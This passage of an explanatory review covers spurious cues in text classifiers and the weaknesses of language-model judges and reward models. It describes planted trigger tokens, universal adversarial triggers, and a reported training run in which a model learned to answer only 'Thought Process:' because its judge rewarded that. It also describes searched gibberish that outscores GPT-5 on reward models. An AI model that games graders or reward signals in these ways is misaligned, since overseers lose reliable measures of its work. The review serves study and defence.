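The counts add up to 25,000, the size of the test set of IMDB, a collection of film reviews split evenly between positive and negative. Given that split, the model with the date planted in class 0 classified at most 12,814 reviews (51.3%) correctly.

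All three models received texts with dates, so the extra length and odd look of a date cannot explain why their predictions differ. Dates also pushed predictions in opposite directions, each time towards the class they had accompanied in training, which is very clear evidence of a spurious cue.

However, the training data made the cue unusually attractive. If a share $s$ of one class contains the date and the two classes are equally large, a rule that uses only the date gets this share of the training texts right:

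$$\frac{1+s}{2}$$

When every text of the class is altered, the rule is always right, and the model has little need to learn anything about films. When half are altered, the rule is right 75% of the time, and when a quarter are, 62.5%. The date still always indicates the correct class when it is present, but the model has to use the rest of the text to do well on texts without it.

For these weaker cues, Mateos Salles and colleagues compared balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, between a clean test set and one with tokens planted as in training. They call the difference "accuracy degradation", which is confusing because accuracy goes up when the planted token accompanies the correct label. The table gives the gain in points for a 335-million-parameter model on IMDB, with half of one class altered.

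| Planted text | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates, 10% of the text's length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Country names, 10% of the text's length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of the text's length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

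When the planted cue was a single country name or tag, a higher rank increased the gain. A smaller model (22 million parameters) showed the same pattern with single tokens, and rank mattered more when at least half of the class was altered. With many planted tokens, a higher rank reduced the gain. Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that higher ranks make models more vulnerable to weak cues but more robust to strong ones.

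The claim about strong cues is doubtful, because the possible gain is limited. A planted token can help only on the altered half of one class, and only where the model would otherwise be wrong. With two classes, it can add at most 25 points, or 1 point if the model already gets 96% of that class right. A small gain could therefore mean that the model does not use the token, or that it had few errors left to correct.

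Higher-rank models may simply have learned the reviews better. Longer training had a similar effect. The rank-1 version of the smaller model gained 20.1 points from planted dates after 500 training steps, but 5.3 after 30,000. On a set of questions with five answer options, where the largest possible gain is about 10 points, several models gained almost exactly that. Adding the date to texts of the opposite class, as in the first experiment, avoids this problem, since a model that relies on the date will then make errors however well it can classify the rest of the text.

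Full fine-tuning also produced this result, with gains of 1.5 to 14.8 points on IMDB across five models, so the warning in the paper's title applies to people who don't use LoRA as well.

Paraphrasing the texts with a language model partly prevented manipulation. In one experiment, it reduced the success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. But paraphrasers often kept planted items that looked meaningful, such as "Einstein" or "Amazon". In eight setups where more than 75% of the planted items survived, manipulation succeeded 62.4% to 85.2% of the time.

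### Weaker cues and cues that are not words

A natural cue rarely appears with only one label. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews with a probability that rose in steps of 25 percentage points, from 0% for one star to 100% for five. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% on test reviews with the pattern reversed.

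They obtained a similar drop when the cue was a category of words. Each review began with a sentence about where the author wrote it, and higher ratings more often came with a country than with a city. Reversing this pattern lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 38.1%, even though the test reviews used countries and cities that had not appeared in training, so BERT had learned to use the category. Rewriting reviews in formal or casual language also worked as a cue, and reversing that pattern lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 41.5%.

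These gaps somewhat overstate the harm, because the cue helps on the first test set as well as hurting on the second. Zhou and colleagues also tested several Llama models and found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

### Trigger words that nobody planted

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tested models trained on unaltered data. They used a search to find short strings that push predictions towards a chosen label when added to almost any input, and called them universal adversarial triggers. The table gives accuracy on inputs of one class before and after they added a trigger to the front of the text or, for sentence pairs, to the front of the hypothesis.

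| Task and model | Trigger | Correct label of the texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word-based network | "zoning tapping fiennes" | Positive | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Film reviews, word-based network | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | Negative | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Film reviews, character-based network | "u^{b" | Positive | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| Film reviews, character-based network | "m&s~" | Negative | 90.1% | 52.2% |
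| SNLI, ESIM | "nobody" | Entailment | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| SNLI, ESIM | "championship" | Entailment | 89.5% | 0.8% |
| SNLI, ESIM | "sleeps" | Neutral | 84.6% | 4.6% |
| SNLI, ESIM | "joyously" | Contradiction | 86.3% | 73.3% |

The SNLI results have the clearest explanation. For each premise in the dataset, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) points out that workers may save effort by following habits, which leave patterns in the text. For instance, an easy way to contradict a premise about people doing something is to write that nobody is doing it. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes a consequence that other researchers found. Models that received only the hypothesis, and so lacked the information needed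 for the task, still did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each hypothesis word is associated with a label by using pointwise mutual information, the measure that Chen and colleagues applied to scrambled sentences. It is high when a word and a label occur together much more often than chance would predict. The trigger words ranked high for the labels they produced, and "nobody" ranked highest. Wallace and colleagues then took three of the words most associated with contradiction and put each in front of hypotheses that the premise entailed. One network's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

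This second test is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because the damaging words were predicted from the training data. The triggers also worked on a third network that Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search. That network was trained on the same collection, so it had probably learned the same associations.

One weakness is that these trigger words may change the meaning of the hypothesis. Putting "nobody" in front of a hypothesis comes close to denying it, and "naked" may add a claim that the premise does not support, which would make "neutral" a reasonable answer. A fall in accuracy on entailed pairs is therefore weaker evidence than a shift to a label that no reading supports. With "nobody", one network labelled 99.43% of entailed pairs as contradictions, but "nobody" is also the trigger most likely to change the meaning. Naik and colleagues' tautologies avoided this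 problem because they left the truth of the hypothesis unchanged.

Annotators' habits do not explain every trigger. On pairs where the correct label was contradiction, the five most effective trigger words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the network. Wallace and colleagues suspect the effect is small because the main cue for entailment is word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which a fixed word cannot increase in every pair.

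In triggers for SQuAD, the words around the answer had some influence, but simple word associations did not fully explain it. A trigger containing "new york" made BiDAF give that answer to 46.7% of questions beginning with "where". When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger unchanged, the success rate was 49.2%. They also built triggers from words that often appear next to real answers, but the best of these did only slightly better than inserting the answer alone.

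They then deleted everything in each question except the question word, and the triggers for "where", "who" and "when" succeeded every time. BiDAF apparently chose text that looked like the right type of answer for the question word, so the cue lay in the relation between question and passage.

The character strings are harder to explain, because an annotator's habit is unlikely to have produced "u^{b". Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole cause. It could push a network towards a default label, but "u^{b" and "m&s~" pushed the network towards opposite labels. Comparing them with random four-character strings would help show whether the network reacts to many such strings or only to rare ones that a search can find.

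On film reviews, researchers also have to keep real sentiment out of the trigger, so Wallace and colleagues excluded words listed in a sentiment dictionary. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the attack without this restriction and obtained triggers such as "sucks lifeless lifeless". A review that begins this way is arguably negative, so the classifier's response is partly reasonable. The paper also lists "comedy" among the three most frequent words in positive reviews, after removing very common words, which may explain why it appeared in Wallace and colleagues' trigger.

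Arockiaraj and colleagues tried retraining as a defence, adding newly found triggers to the training data in each round. Accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, still below the original model's 89% on the same kind of review without a trigger.

### How a name reaches the prediction

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted cues to find out what happens inside a network when it uses one. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones. The names appeared in only 72 of the training reviews (0.3%). After training GPT-2, an early language model, to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive, they swapped the names in the test reviews.

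| Test reviews | Original name | Name linked to positive reviews | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review that contained the name linked to the opposite label. When each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews, and with its expected label only 80% of the time, the name linked to the opposite label still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

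GPT-2 represents each position in a text as a list of numbers, which attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) update layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 produces its answer at the last position, which follows the review and the instructions.

To measure how far a component's output $z$ favours one label, Eshuijs and colleagues calculated

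$$LD(z) = z \cdot (u_A - u_B)$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the lists of numbers the network uses to score the answers "A" and "B". Because the network adds the outputs of its components together, this calculation gives an estimate of each one's direct contribution to the answer.

They located the important components by replacing parts of one run with parts of another, a method called path patching:

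1. They ran GPT-2 on a positive review with the name linked to negative reviews.
2. They ran it on the same review with a random name of equal length in tokens, and stored the output of every component.
3. They repeated the first run, but inserted the stored output of one component, and measured how much the difference between the two answer scores changed.

A few attention heads in the late layers, which Eshuijs and colleagues call label heads, had the largest direct effect, and one had a larger effect than the rest. A second round of patching showed that the label heads depended mainly on MLPs, especially the first one. In their account, the MLPs retrieve features of the name at the name's position, and the label heads then copy evidence for a label from there to the last position.

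In GPT-2, each position has access only to the text before it, so label evidence stored at an actor's name cannot reflect anything the reviewer writes afterwards. In this sense, GPT-2 commits to a label early. But the heads that use this evidence are in the late layers, so the rest of the review could still outweigh it, and in many reviews it did.

To test causation, Eshuijs and colleagues reversed the replacement. They ran GPT-2 on reviews containing a random name and inserted the activations that the planted name had produced, but only along the path from the first MLP through the label heads to the answer.

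| Test reviews | Random name | Name linked to negative reviews | Random name with the inserted activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

They calculated that this route alone reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the rest must depend on other parts of the network.

They also switched off the heads that contributed most to the difference between the labels. The average accuracy loss from an opposing name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than 1 point. Most of the remaining loss was on negative reviews, where the positive name still lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Later heads can sometimes compensate for switched-off heads, which may limit this remedy in larger networks. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names,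 and only GPT-2, so it is unclear whether words like "nobody" affect predictions through a similar mechanism.

### Finding and checking cues automatically

Planted cues are also useful for testing tools that look for shortcuts, because the right answer is known. *DISCO* (2024) inserts decoys into training data for this purpose and counts the tool as successful if it finds them. With ordinary data, a tool has to find out both which cues exist and which of them a model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both steps:

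1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the hypothesis contains "never".
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label, and repeats the check on separate data.
3. A screening step looks at texts that contain a pattern but have a different correct label. It keeps the pattern if the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on them.
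4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. The classifier labels both versions, and the program measures the average change in the probability of the associated label.

If $x'_j$ is the edited version of text $x_j$, $y$ is the associated label and there are $m$ pairs, the average change is

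$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[p_y(x'_j) - p_y(x_j)\right]$$

The method counts a pattern as a cue the classifier uses if removing it lowers this probability by more than a set minimum and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. This is in effect a noise-injection test in reverse, since it removes a suspected cue from a natural text instead of adding one.

On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including negation for contradiction and several forms of word overlap for entailment. The check confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not respond to three contradiction patterns that BERT used. Both models had trained on the same data, so a strong association in a dataset is not enough to show that a given model relies on it.

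When the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", the odds of contradiction were about ten times as high. But neither model depended on this pattern when the edits preserved the meaning. Sentences paired this way often do contradict each other, so the models may have been responding to the contradiction itself.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns in training. In their most successful method for BERT, a small model predicts the label from the patterns alone. Training combines this prediction with BERT's, so relying on the same patterns does less to lower BERT's training loss. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from about 52% to 65%, though the results varied by several points between training runs, and its MultiNLI accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of normal training. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained about 4 points.

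In an audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label, so a few of the measured changes may be legitimate responses to a changed meaning. An edit can also alter other features, and GPT-4o often removed several patterns at once. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured change as an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes.

On sentiment, the check confirmed none of the thirteen patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct because the patterns were sentiment words, which are real evidence about a review. Sentiment classifiers could still have spurious cues that the search missed, since it sampled only 5,000 texts. A name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews would appear in about 15 of them, and Eshuijs and colleagues changed many of GPT-2's predictions with a cue that was no more common.

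### Whether generative classifiers avoid shortcuts

Most of the classifiers so far are discriminative, which means that they learn the probability of a label given the text. A generative classifier learns how probable the text is given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P(y')}$$

Naive Bayes is the simplest example of a generative classifier. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) describes how to build one with a neural network, by putting the label in front of each training text and training the network to predict the text that follows. To classify a new text, the network can try each label in turn and choose the one that makes the text most probable, after allowing for how common each label is.

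*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) proposes that this training helps because the model has to account for the whole input, not just the few features that best separate the labels. In its image and text experiments, generative classifiers consistently did better when the test data differed from the training data. Lowd and Meek's spam filter results fit this idea, because the strongest good word moved spam much further towards the threshold in the discriminative maximum entropy filter than in the generative naive Bayes filter.

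One word can still dominate the prediction even when the classifier accounts for the whole text. Each token adds its own term to the log-odds, as in naive Bayes, but the term now also depends on the tokens before it. Suppose a planted word has a probability of 1 in 100 under one label and 1 in 100,000 under the other. That word alone adds 6.9 to the log-odds of the first label. The prediction changes only if the rest of the text favors the other label by more than 6.9.

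Kasa, Raavi and colleagues tested the general claim in *Generative vs Discriminative?* (ICML 2026). They object that earlier evidence often came from images or compared models that also differed in architecture. In one set of experiments on tabular data, they gave both kinds of classifier the same data, the same training procedure and similar sizes (about 17,000 and 18,000 parameters). They then compared BERT and GPT-2 classifiers on film reviews with planted cues and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not.

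Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group of texts where a classifier does worst. On CivilComments, the groups combine a label with a mention of an identity, such as a religion. A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail often on one group. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, a normally trained BERT classified 92.6% of the comments correctly overall but only 59.0% of those in its worst group.

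When spurious cues were easy to use, the purely generative classifiers in Kasa and colleagues' experiments had competitive average accuracy but much lower worst-group accuracy. Variants that only approximate the joint probability of text and label often did better. The matched experiments make architecture and size unlikely explanations, so developers should not assume that a generative classifier will ignore shortcuts. Generative classifiers may still do better on some other kinds of change in the data, since their success there may depend on how strong and common the cues are.

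### What a changed prediction can establish

A label flip is good evidence of a spurious cue if the token often appears with the new label in the training data and similar tokens without that association have little effect. The planted date passed this test because the base model was also given dates. The word "tv" passed part of it, since it was identified from the data in advance, but an equally long and common word with no link to any label would have been a useful comparison.

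Without such comparisons, length, position and unfamiliarity remain possible explanations, and none of these experiments separates all three from the effect of a learned association. Mateos Salles and colleagues did compare positions, and found rank-1 gains of 4.14 points with a single date at the beginning, 4.21 at the end and 4.24 at a random place. But the date was in the same kind of place in training and testing, so the comparison does not show whether a cue learned at the start of a text also works at the end.

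Training two copies of a model can separate the explanations. One copy is trained with the token planted in a single class, the other with the same number of insertions spread evenly over all classes. Both copies then have the token in their training data, and adding it to a test text lengthens the text equally for both. If adding the token shifts only the first copy's predictions toward the planted class, the association between token and class is responsible. This test is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large one, and outsiders who cannot retrain the model cannot run it.

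The opposite inference, that stable predictions mean there are no spurious cues, is even weaker. Eshuijs and colleagues' GPT-2 model correctly classified 83.1% of positive reviews with a random name, close to the 84.1% average with the original names. A tester who used only random names would have concluded that names did not matter, but one particular name lowered accuracy to 63.5%.

Random words are unlikely to include such a name. If a classifier relies on one word in a vocabulary of 30,000, and the tester adds ten strings of twenty random words each, the chance that the word appears is about 0.7%. Random characters have almost no chance of spelling it. Similarly, training on random noise that never involves the cue word does little to reduce the model's reliance on it.

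Some cues cannot be tested by adding a string to the text. Word overlap depends on both sentences in a pair, and the formal style that BERT relied on in Zhou and colleagues' experiment runs through the whole review. To test for these cues, a tester has to rewrite the text.

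## Language-model judges and reward models that credit empty or meaningless answers

A large language model can classify texts without training on the task. The developer writes a prompt with instructions or a few labelled examples, adds the text to classify, and compares the probabilities the model gives each label name as the next word. For a film review, the label names might be "Positive" and "Negative".

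Developers also use language models to grade answers, usually ones that another language model wrote. A judge receives a question $q$, an answer $o$ and often a correct reference answer $a^*$ for comparison, and it outputs a verdict:

$$J(q, a^*, o) \rightarrow \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

A reward model instead outputs a score $r(q, o)$, which should be higher for better answers. Many developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, $o_w$, to the other, $o_l$. Training maximises the probability that the model gives to this preference:

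$$P(o_w \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(q,o_w) - r(q,o_l))}}$$

If one answer scores 1.4 higher than the other, the model assigns the higher-scoring answer an 80% chance of being preferred. A reward model therefore classifies pairs, although it scores each answer separately.

The correct verdict on a meaningless answer is "no", whereas a meaningless review has no correct sentiment. A judge therefore already has something like the "invalid" label that Gupta and colleagues had to add to their classifiers. The natural measure is the false positive rate, the share of empty or meaningless answers that the judge marks as correct.

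### Measuring bias with an empty input

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used meaningless inputs to correct a classifier. They gave GPT-3 two labelled reviews, "Subpar acting." (negative) and "Beautiful film." (positive), and then asked for the sentiment of "N/A". "N/A" supports neither label, so each should have received a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

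They treated the excess as a bias of the whole prompt and divided it out. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability of label $k$ for the text $x$, and $p_k(\varnothing)$ is its probability for the content-free input, the corrected probability is

$$\tilde{p}_k(x) = \frac{p_k(x)/p_k(\varnothing)}{\sum_j p_j(x)/p_j(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the model assigns "N/A" a 0.7 probability of being positive and a review 0.6. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for negative. The corrected probability of positive is 0.86/2.19, or about 0.39, so the label flips to negative. With two labels, the correction subtracts the log-odds of the empty input from those of the review, which here is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

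Zhao and colleagues traced the bias to GPT-3's tendency to predict labels that were frequent among the examples in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and label names that are common words. In one test, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative when most of the examples in its prompt were positive but the last was negative.

The correction often raised accuracy substantially. With no examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. The model had little room to improve on tasks where it was already accurate. With eight examples, its accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.6% to 95.3%.

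Random characters also worked as the empty input. On film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A", and 79.3% with "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds". Different empty inputs therefore reveal somewhat different biases, and Zhao and colleagues averaged over three of them in their main experiments.

### A training run that rewarded two words

A biased judge does more harm when its verdicts train another model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions and receives a reward of 1 if the judge outputs "yes" and 0 otherwise. Training then makes rewarded answers more likely.

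*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of this kind that collapsed. The language model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. During training, its answers shrank sharply to under 30 tokens. When tested afterwards on another 5,000 questions, the model answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers as correct.

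The collapse makes sense given the rewards. If a model can solve 60% of the questions and the judge grades real answers perfectly, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6. A two-word phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar finding in mathematical training, where a model began to produce empty symbols and gibberish on its own because a judge rewarded them. The researchers then tested such answers on several other judges.

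### Ten empty answers

To find out how common the fault was, Zhao and colleagues tested judges with ten fixed answers, none of which says anything about the question:

- a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon
- "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step."
- "Solution" and its equivalents in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish

They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five collections. Multi-subject RLVR has 6,000 factual and common-sense questions, and the sample from NaturalReasoning has 5,000 open-ended ones. The other three are mathematical: GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems), MATH (5,000 harder school problems) and AIME (933 competition problems). That makes 182,520 empty answers for each judge.

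Every judge also received the correct answer. The general-purpose models had explicit instructions to output "no" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Omni-Judge and General-Verifier are models trained specifically for judging. The table gives false positive rates in percent, averaged over the ten answers. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one collection.

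| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 85.6 | 82.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
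| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

Acceptance rates vary widely between equally empty answers, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time, a blank space 35.9% and a comma 0.3%, so it would have seemed almost perfectly robust in a test that used only commas. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of the AIME problems and "Solution" for 0.1%.

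Testing judges on only one set of questions can mislead in the same way. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest average of these judges on the multi-subject questions, but it accepted more than a quarter of the empty answers on AIME.

These gaps also make it hard to fix a judge with the correction from *Calibrate Before Use*. The bias is near zero for a comma and large for a blank space, so one empty input cannot measure it. Even a perfect correction would only give the empty answer an even chance of "yes", when the right verdict is "no".

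LLaMA3-70B accepted nearly all the empty or meaningless answers, but it was 92.5% accurate on VerifyBench, a set of real answers that people had graded. Its score there was just as high when right and wrong answers counted equally, so it must have rejected most of the wrong ones. The fault is specific to empty or meaningless answers, and an ordinary accuracy test will miss it.

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review of errors by automatic graders, still quotes the averages for LLaMA3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1.

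### Why a capable judge accepts an empty answer

Larger judges did not reliably have lower false positive rates. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model's low rate does not show that it judges well, because its verdicts on real answers barely matched people's, and a judge that always outputs "no" would have a false positive rate of zero.

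Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves, compare their own solution with the reference answer, and output "yes" if the two match, regardless of the submitted answer. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the submitted answer and the reference. The false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

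The mathematical results support the explanation well, but the results on NaturalReasoning and those from LLaMA3-70B do not fit it. If a judge accepts when its own solution matches the reference, it should accept less often on problems it cannot solve. Qwen2.5-72B did accept less often on the competition problems than on school arithmetic, but LLaMA3-70B accepted more often, although it probably did not solve many of them.

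Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt is a simple remedy for mathematics, where an answer such as "76" can be compared directly with the reference. Zhao and colleagues advise caution in other subjects, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Having judges reason before giving a verdict was less dependable. In a test of four judges, each reasoned step by step, and the majority of five sampled verdicts decided each answer. The average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Reasoning had made GPT-4.1 more stable in the tests with long strings of pseudo-words, so the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the model and the task.

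Reasoning and voting changed together in this experiment, so their effects are hard to separate. A majority vote cannot help when most verdicts are wrong. For example, if each of five independent verdicts has an 80% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 94% of the time.

### Training a judge on opening sentences

The remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose is a form of rejection training. They started from 160,000 examples that other researchers had published, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a verdict. They then added 20,000 worthless answers:

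1. They drew 20,000 questions at random from the existing examples.
2. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence and gave it the label "no".

One such sentence states only that the solution requires finding the mode, median and average of some students' donations. It fits the question but contains no answer. None of the added sentences was identical to any of the ten test answers.

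They trained two Qwen2.5 models, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, on the combined 180,000 examples. The most useful comparison is with Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge that other researchers had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on only the 160,000 ordinary examples. In the table, kappa measures how closely a judge's verdicts match human ones, and the VerifyBench columns give accuracy on real answers.

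| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Kappa with people | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 89.05% | 80.20% |
| Multi-sub RM, ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 95.00% | 82.50% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 94.45% | 84.40% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 95.15% | 86.80% |
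| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 | 94.15% | 84.30% |

Both new judges had near-zero false positive rates, but most of the improvement over the untrained model came without the added sentences. Ordinary examples had already lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The 20,000 opening sentences removed most of what was left, and nearly all of that was on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. (The specially trained judges also used a different prompt from the general-purpose ones, which may account for part of the first drop.)

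The ordinary verdicts came from Qwen2.5-72B, the same judge that had accepted "Thought Process:" in the collapsed run. A judge with a serious fault on empty answers can apparently still label real ones well.

Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the people gave the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If both gave a "yes" verdict half of the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.90 means they matched on 95% of answers. Five of the paper's authors graded 500 answers, and their majority vote was used as the human verdict.

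The added training examples did not measurably harm Master-RM-7B's judging of ordinary answers. Its kappa was 0.01 below that of Multi-sub RM, a difference of two or three answers out of 500. It was 0.55 points less accurate on VerifyBench but 1.9 points more accurate on the harder version. Whether they harmed Master-RM-32B's judging is unknown, because nobody trained a model of that size on the ordinary examples alone.

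Zhao and colleagues labelled every opening sentence "no" because such sentences rarely contain an answer. But the first sentence of a solution to an easy question may sometimes state the answer, and those examples would train the judge to reject short correct answers. A rise in false rejections could go unnoticed if the false positive rate were low. According to *Checking the Checkers*, one mathematical reward model accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

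Training on sentences about particular problems also protected the judges against colons and blank spaces. The protection transferred better than it did for Naik and colleagues, who tested transfer from one tautology to another. But all ten test answers were short, and none was found by searching for answers that fool the retrained judges.

### Judging two identical answers

Some judges compare two answers and either pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges by having them compare an answer with itself. Any verdict other than a tie is then an error, whatever the answer contains.

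In a preliminary test, three judges each received 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs that contained only spaces. All three declared a tie on every ordinary pair, but Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 40 empty pairs and all 40 pairs of spaces. Reporting only its 67% error rate across all 120 pairs would have hidden the fact that it made no errors on ordinary text.

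The 80 errors are also weaker evidence than they look, because the judge in effect failed on only two inputs. Each kind of empty pair used a single prompt, repeated 40 times with settings that remove randomness. Software that rejects empty answers before judging would avoid both failures.

A judge could pass this test by always declaring a tie, so Usami and colleagues also checked whether judges could recognise a better answer. In their main study, two Qwen judges graded 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public collection of answers for testing reward models. Neither judge preferred either copy in an identical pair, so the true error rate is plausibly below 3%.

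When one answer was better, the judges chose it in 82% and 87% of pairs with a neutral prompt, but in only 59% and 79% with a stricter one. The same judge could therefore be fairly useful or barely better than a coin toss depending on the prompt, even though its record on identical answers was perfect with both.

### Random gibberish compared with searched gibberish

A reward model has no label for nonsense, but it should score nonsense below a sensible answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for two reward models from the Skywork series, one of which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. They used 100 prompts and compared every nonsensical answer with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

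Their random strings were 2,048 tokens long, with each token drawn at random from the vocabulary. Their searched strings, also gibberish to a human reader, came from a program that optimised against the reward model's scores. They made eight strings of each kind for every prompt.

| Answer | Mean score, Llama-based model | Beat GPT-5's answer | Mean score, Qwen-based model | Beat GPT-5's answer |
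|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5 | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.42 | 0.0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Searched gibberish | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |

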